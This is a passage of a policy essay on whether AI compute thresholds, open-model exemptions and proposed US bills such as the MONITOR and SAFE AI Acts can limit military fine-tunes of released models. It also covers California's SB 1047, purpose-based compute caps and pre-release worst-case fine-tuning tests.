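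The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at that point. The largest well-known open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the exemption did not yet free any model above the threshold. The exemption would have mattered more over time, because each stronger open release would also have exempted weaker closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

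The exemption ended any attempt to contain the models that militaries can most easily adapt. Chinese units that asked suppliers for DeepSeek and Qwen would not have needed an American licence anyway, and an army downloading Llama would not have needed one either. The MIRI draft limits how much training an army may add to such a model, but a fine-tune using 10^21 FLOP is well below that limit.

### The American bills of late 2026

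Members of Congress have since proposed to regulate models by testing them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft. It followed an outline that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

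Testing a finished model measures the effects of post-training even if the law doesn't count the computing used for it, because the model's score includes whatever RL added. Under the MONITOR Act, for instance, a developer that got o3's abilities out of GPT-4o's base model would still need approval to release the result. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could cover gains from any stage of training.

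A bill would cover an army's fine-tuned version of a released model only if the bill treated a modified copy as a new model and applied to the army or its contractor. Even then, an American law would not bind a foreign military that had downloaded the weights. Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December.

California's legislature had tried to define such copies in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A model already above 10^26 operations would have become a new regulated model after fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill classed copies with less fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, as derivatives of the original. It would therefore have covered small changes, but only to models that started above 10^26 operations, which excludes the 10^25 base model in the example.

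### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this but reply that a threshold is only meant to pick out models for closer inspection. Pistillo and Villalobos describe it as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models, which then face evaluations and reporting duties. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. The AI Act also lets the Commission place a model in the highest risk class on other grounds, even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

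That is a good answer to the objection that compute is a poor measure of capability. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A rough filter may be enough to decide which of a few dozen companies should give testers access.

This still doesn't show that capping pretraining limits what militaries can build. That conclusion depends on derivative models below the compute threshold being weak, and a filter provides no evidence about models it doesn't select. Military fine-tunes will nearly always fall below the threshold.

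Regulators could lower the threshold to 10^21 operations, but the rule would then cover routine work at universities and small companies. It would still be very hard to enforce, because a single chip can do that much computing in twelve days. To limit military derivatives, a rule would have to count something other than the training compute added after pretraining.

Two proposals from November 2026 count computing by its purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing between serving customers, safety and capabilities research, and want independent auditors to check the figures. Companies would then cap the share that goes to capabilities, so a lab couldn't escape a pretraining limit by moving the same chips to RL. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the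 purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition that such a cap could use. They treat activities that need little computing as negligible, which makes sense for slowing the largest labs but leaves out almost everything a military contractor does to a downloaded model.

A rule aimed at militaries would have to test the complete system, with its tools, private data and inference budget, on the task the military cares about. But few militaries would let foreign inspectors run such tests on classified systems, and the system would already exist by the time it was tested.

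Outsiders usually have their last practical chance to intervene before a developer publishes the base model. At that point, testers could apply worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did to gpt-oss, and report what the model can do after 10^21 or 10^23 FLOP of further training. They would have to repeat the tests regularly, because new training methods may improve a model that earlier methods did not.
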